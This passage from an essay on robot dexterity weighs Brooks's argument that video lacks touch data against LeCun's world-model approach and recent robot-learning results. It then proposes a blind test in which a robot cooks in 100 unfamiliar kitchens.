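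Driving also takes a different kind of skill from housework. A driving mistake can kill someone, but a car has to avoid touching things, and a few centimetres rarely matter, whereas a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on. The taxis refute the broad claim that deep learning can't be trusted to act in the physical world, but not the claim about housework. One reliable taxi service can also take so much mapping and testing that a company could hardly afford to do the same for every kitchen.

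### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Some companies hope to avoid the shortage of robot data by training on videos of people at work. Rodney Brooks, whose date-specific forecasts about robots have mostly held up, argued against this in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a video records none of what they detect. He describes an experiment in which a woman lit a match in a few seconds, then took about four times as long once her fingertips were numb, even though she could still see the match and knew what to do. Brooks adds that there are no established ways to record and store touch data like those for sound and images.

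Robot-learning researchers can reply that cameras reveal a lot about touch, such as when cloth stretches or an object slips. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models begin to benefit from videos of people as the models are scaled up. That month, its robot also unlocked a door with a key, a task that the person who set the challenge called extremely hard without force sensing. But the robot took about five times as long as a person, and its success rate averaged about 52% across the set of challenges.

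The results so far mostly support Brooks. Robots can learn some delicate tasks mainly by sight, but they do them slowly and unreliably. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots in commercial use that rely on learning to handle varied objects, has a sense of touch. However, Brooks's argument is about the data, not the learning method. If someone built good artificial skin and collected enough data with it, a neural network could also learn from touch.

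### Would world models help?

LeCun blames the method more than the data. He thinks robots need a world model that predicts what an action will lead to, and he left Meta to found a company around the idea. A robot that imitates people learns what they did, while one with a world model could choose an action nobody had demonstrated. It would look for the actions a₁, …, aₙ that minimise

distance(P(s, a₁, …, aₙ), g)

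where s is a summary of the current scene, g is a summary of the desired one, and P is the network's prediction of where the actions lead. LeCun wants the network to predict these summaries and not every pixel, because most visual detail is irrelevant or unpredictable. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80% of the time.

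The 2026 BEHAVIOR results give the idea some support. The second- and third-placed teams used world action models, which learn to predict future video together with the robot's movements. But He's team attributes its result to its whole system. Its basic model completed only 21.3% of attempts, and specialised add-ons and better movement control nearly doubled that. These models also generate video, which LeCun considers the wrong approach. He and colleagues cite an experiment with a related model in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than removing it when the robot acts. The benefit may therefore come mainly from richer training, not from the kind of planning LeCun proposes. A robot that succeeded using a world model would still count against the claimed limit, since world models are also deep learning.

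### A hundred unfamiliar kitchens

Cooking would be a good test because it combines most of the difficulties, and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen was one of the tasks in Marcus's offer to Musk. Organisers would recruit 100 households whose kitchens no robot developer had visited or recorded, and nobody could map the kitchens beforehand. Each household would ask for an ordinary meal and supply the ingredients uncut. The robot would get a ten-minute spoken tour and then work alone, using whatever pans, knives and appliances were there. A safety monitor could stop it but not steer it. The organisers would publish full video of every run at normal speed.

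On another day, a competent home cook who was also new to the kitchen would make the same meal. The household would judge both meals without knowing who made which. To overturn the claim for cooking, the robot would have to produce at least 96 acceptable meals out of 100 without injuring anyone or damaging the kitchen, and take no longer on average than the cooks. Ninety-six successes would show with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above 90%. A robot that succeeded 98% of the time would reach 96 successes about 95% of the time.

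A developer could narrow the claim sooner by having a robot fold a basket of mixed laundry in each home. The robots that Rivière and Denain assessed took about five times as long as a person to fold towels, and about twenty times as long with an inside-out T-shirt.
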